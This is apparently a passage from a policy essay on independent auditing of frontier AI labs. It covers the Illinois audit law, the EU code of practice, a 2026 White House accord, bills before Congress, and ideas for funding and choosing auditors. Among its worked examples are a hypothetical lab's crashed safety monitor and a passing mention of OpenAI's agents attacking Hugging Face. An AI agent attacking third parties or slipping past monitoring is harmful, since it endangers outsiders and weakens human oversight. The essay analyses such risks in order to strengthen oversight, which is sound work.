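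On paper, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Employees are a weaker source, because the Act protects certain staff who report dangers to the state, federal authorities or particular colleagues, but doesn't protect them for telling the auditor. An engineer who told Larkspur's auditor about the crashed monitor might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

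Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. This is close to the meta-transparency Apollo negotiated with OpenAI. Illinois's attorney general also receives the redacted copy, and gets a redacted version on request. The attorney general might want to know whether a redaction hides a training method or a failed safeguard, but starts with the version the lab edited. The Act does exempt unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them.

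A bad audit does not stop a launch. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, by suing a lab that broke its own framework, skipped the audit or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fines are the same as New York's. Misleading statements are exempt if the lab made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It is fair to excuse honest mistakes, but the problem Olah described is sincere people whose judgement is biased towards good news, and the exception would cover many of their statements.

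### Europe's larger fines

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Labs can show compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a lab must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model. A lab can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the lab looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The lab initially decides whether an exception applies, but it must justify its approach to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under the code, labs should also give some outside researchers free access after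 release and not retaliate against them for testing in good faith or publishing what they find.

The code lets the lab choose its evaluator, much as Illinois law does, but the law behind the code has far heavier penalties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.2 billion, almost exactly the amount needed to deter Larkspur. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers address the two links that American state law leaves weakest, access and consequence, if the Commission is willing to use them against companies that European businesses and governments depend on.

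### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and use. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

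The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

There were also no dates until early December, when the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls, and will "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because the auditors may start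 a month before the companies have the standards they will be judged against.

The accord is weakest on what "independent" means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and an auditor might even judge controls that it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but anyone can check the accord's text for these omissions.

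Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from competitors who cut corners. If Larkspur can choose between a three-month audit for $3 million and a two-week audit for $300,000, and both count, the careful firm will either lose the contract or start doing faster audits.

The dispute over independence already has practical effects. OpenAI counts its embedded assessors towards the accord, and Anthropic could offer either its business partner Accenture or METR, since both would satisfy the text as written. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

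A committee of the lab's own board receives the auditor's report, much as OpenAI's safety committee receives Transluce's, and none of the four layers involves publishing it. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board might give the reports a reader outside the companies, depending on who sits on it and what they can demand.

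### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would use licensed verification organisations, which are private bodies that examine a model or a company and certify that it meets requirements. A licence gives the verifier something to lose besides its client. If Larkspur pays $3 million for an audit and the licence is worth $30 million in future business, the verifier has a strong reason not to risk the licence to keep one customer.

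That works only if the licensing body checks the verifiers' work and can tell when they were too lenient. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier accused of leniency can reply that it met the standard its client had chosen. And if labs may choose among the licensed organisations, they have a reason to look for a lenient one, as bond issuers do with rating agencies.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Victims could use this rule without waiting for a regulator to act, as Hugging Face might have done after OpenAI's agents attacked it, but only once the harm had happened. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities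 grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, and frontier labs release several new models in that time.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases by requiring approval before a company can launch an advanced model. In the invented example, Larkspur ships its faulty model unless outsiders get access, find the fault and publish it, and a penalty follows. If Larkspur needed approval, it could not ship without giving access, and the regulator could stop the launch by refusing approval, without publishing anything. Only finding the fault would remain uncertain. The chance of stopping the faulty model would rise to 50%. Without approval, it is at most 8.4%, and it is that high only if every penalty comes in time to stop the launch.

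Requiring approval also delays safe models. If nine of every ten models are safe and each approval takes two months, the delays to the safe models add up to eighteen months, in return for an even chance of stopping the unsafe one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the unsafe model could do. It clearly isn't worthwhile for a model that sometimes flatters its users, but it probably is for one that could disable hospitals across a country. This suggests requiring approval only above a high threshold of danger.

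### Amodei's November plan

Amodei signed the accord in September and then asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed requiring frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

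Much of this would turn what Anthropic now does by choice into a duty for every lab. It would also remove the advantage of keeping evaluators out, since doing so would break the law. The waiting period is the most original part because it covers a lab's internal use of a model, while most rules concentrate on the release. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give an evaluator about three to four times the three weeks that Larkspur's evaluator had, and the evaluation would take place before the lab's next model depended on the result.

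David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Some of its terms would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a smaller competitor, which would have to hire people to write risk assessments that Anthropic already writes. But a fixed wait would delay every lab that builds a much stronger model by the same number of days, and the leading lab will usually build one first. The power to block training could be used against Anthropic before anyone else. A regulator could also adopt the plan without adopting Anthropic's preferences on the important question of who the evaluators should be.

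### Loosening the lab's grip

Evaluators' financial dependence on labs is the easiest kind to end. Labs could pay into a common pool in proportion to their revenue, and a body they do not control could pay the evaluators from it. Illinois already requires each large developer to pay its share of the state's cost of administering the Act, and legislators could extend that charge to cover audits. Congress took a similar approach to the board that inspects accounting firms by funding it through a fee on listed companies.

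Pooled money does little if the lab still chooses who receives it, so someone else has to choose the auditor. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, needs a large supply of auditors. A small field could instead follow British financial regulators, who can appoint an expert (a "skilled person" in law) to review a bank at the bank's expense. An AI regulator could appoint a team with the right expertise for, say, three years and then replace it.

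Re-checks make a false report risky for the evaluator, but the penalty has to be heavy if the chance of being caught is low. Suppose an auditor could keep a $2 million contract by leaving out an awkward finding. The regulator has a second team repeat one audit in five, and that team notices half of such omissions. The auditor then has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so the loss has to exceed $20 million to deter it. Losing a licence could easily cost a busy firm that much, but a reprimand would not. These numbers are invented too, but the calculation is the same as Larkspur's.

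Accounting offers a good model for protection from retaliation. When an American listed company dismisses its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor and ask it to state publicly whether the disclosure is accurate. Anthropic has had to follow this rule for its accountants since it listed, but no such rule covers the people who assess its models. If one did, Anthropic could still stop inviting METR to assess its models, but it could not do so quietly. The European code's ban on retaliation helps outside researchers who test models after release. Staff who talk to evaluators need similar protection, and Illinois could easily add the auditor to the list of people whom employees may safely tell.

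Insurers are unusual in that they lose money if they wrongly conclude that a model is safe. In the nineteenth century, American insurers began inspecting the steam boilers they covered because they had to pay when one exploded. A comparable market is starting for AI agents. Desai cites a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established kind of security audit with quarterly technical tests.

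An insurer that covers Larkspur for $1 billion, and expects a 2% chance each year of having to pay it all, would lose an average of $20 million a year. An audit that halved the risk would save it $10 million a year, so it could sensibly refuse to cover Larkspur without a $3 million audit. But the insurer would pay no more than $1 billion, however large the disaster. Insurers could therefore be good at making labs guard against break-ins like the one at Hugging Face but poor at preventing the catastrophes that most worry the evaluators. A rich enough lab can also go without insurance unless the law requires it.

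Using reviewers who are appointed by outsiders and paid from a pool seems to be the best combination on this list. It removes the lab's control over who reviews it and who gets paid, and the other measures can be added as the field grows. However, it needs a public body to make the appointments, which raises the question of whether that body can be trusted.

### Who would watch the licensing body?

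Labs know more about their models than any regulator does, can offer the regulator's staff far higher pay, and will lobby over every rule. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, about auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. The amendments may well have improved the bill, but they also gave Anthropic some say in how its future auditors will work.

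A government can capture the body as easily as an industry can. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The three bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the same department. An administration that wanted to promote American AI, or punish a lab for refusing it a contract, could then influence who received a licence and which models passed.

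Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders and published reasons for its decisions would help, but more than one enforcer is probably the better protection. California's attorney general sued OpenAI while the White House was telling companies to police themselves. Because none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a captured federal regulator could not end scrutiny by itself. It could still do harm if labs used its certificates to persuade courts and customers that all other criticism was unnecessary.

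### Too few auditors and young tests

The accord asks six companies to find external auditors within weeks, but only a handful of organisations have ever assessed a frontier lab from the inside. Some companies will probably hire large consultancies with plenty of staff but little experience of frontier models. Illinois allowed more time, and MultiState notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise the state's law requires.

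A legal duty that takes effect on a set date is also one of the better ways to create expertise in AI auditing, since few people will train as AI auditors unless they expect to find work. In the meantime, it would help to form mixed teams. Desai suggests combining technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. The European exception for labs that cannot find an evaluator is reasonable for now, but it rewards labs for a shortage they could help end by paying evaluators more. Setting an end date for the exception would remove that reward.

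The shortage of good tests is a harder problem. Nobody can yet certify that a model will never turn against its makers, and a certificate implying otherwise would be worse than none. But auditors could have found much of what went wrong in 2026 with existing methods. An ordinary auditor with access could have noticed the missing answer in Anthropic's survey, or checked whether OpenAI had disclosed all its incidents. While researchers work on better tests, auditors can start by checking such facts and stating how far they had to trust the company, as the AI Assurance Levels would require.

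### Box-ticking

New York City's audit law has led to few published audits. Since 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers and found results for 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether their tools influenced hiring enough for the law to apply, so outsiders could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or exempt from it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes the law as too narrow to change what employers did, and warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

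The Illinois Act sets thresholds for computing power and revenue, which leave a lab much less room to decide that the law does not apply. But auditors check a lab against a framework that the lab wrote, so the easiest way to get a clean report is to promise less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unsafe models, and an auditor checking compliance in March would have had one fewer promise to check. The Act does require a lab to publish a justification within 30 days of making an important change to its framework. It would be stronger if the auditor also had to say whether the framework was good enough.

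### The cost to small developers

A $5 million audit would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 1% of its revenue, but would cost a company a hundred times larger only 0.01%. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. This is the fairest version of the accusation that safety rules protect the leading labs.

Illinois addresses this by exempting companies below the revenue threshold from the audit. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. But a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue, so a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model as capable as Larkspur's without having to be audited. Legislators could close that gap without bankrupting the start-up by requiring audits of any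 sufficiently capable model and paying for small companies' audits from the common pool.
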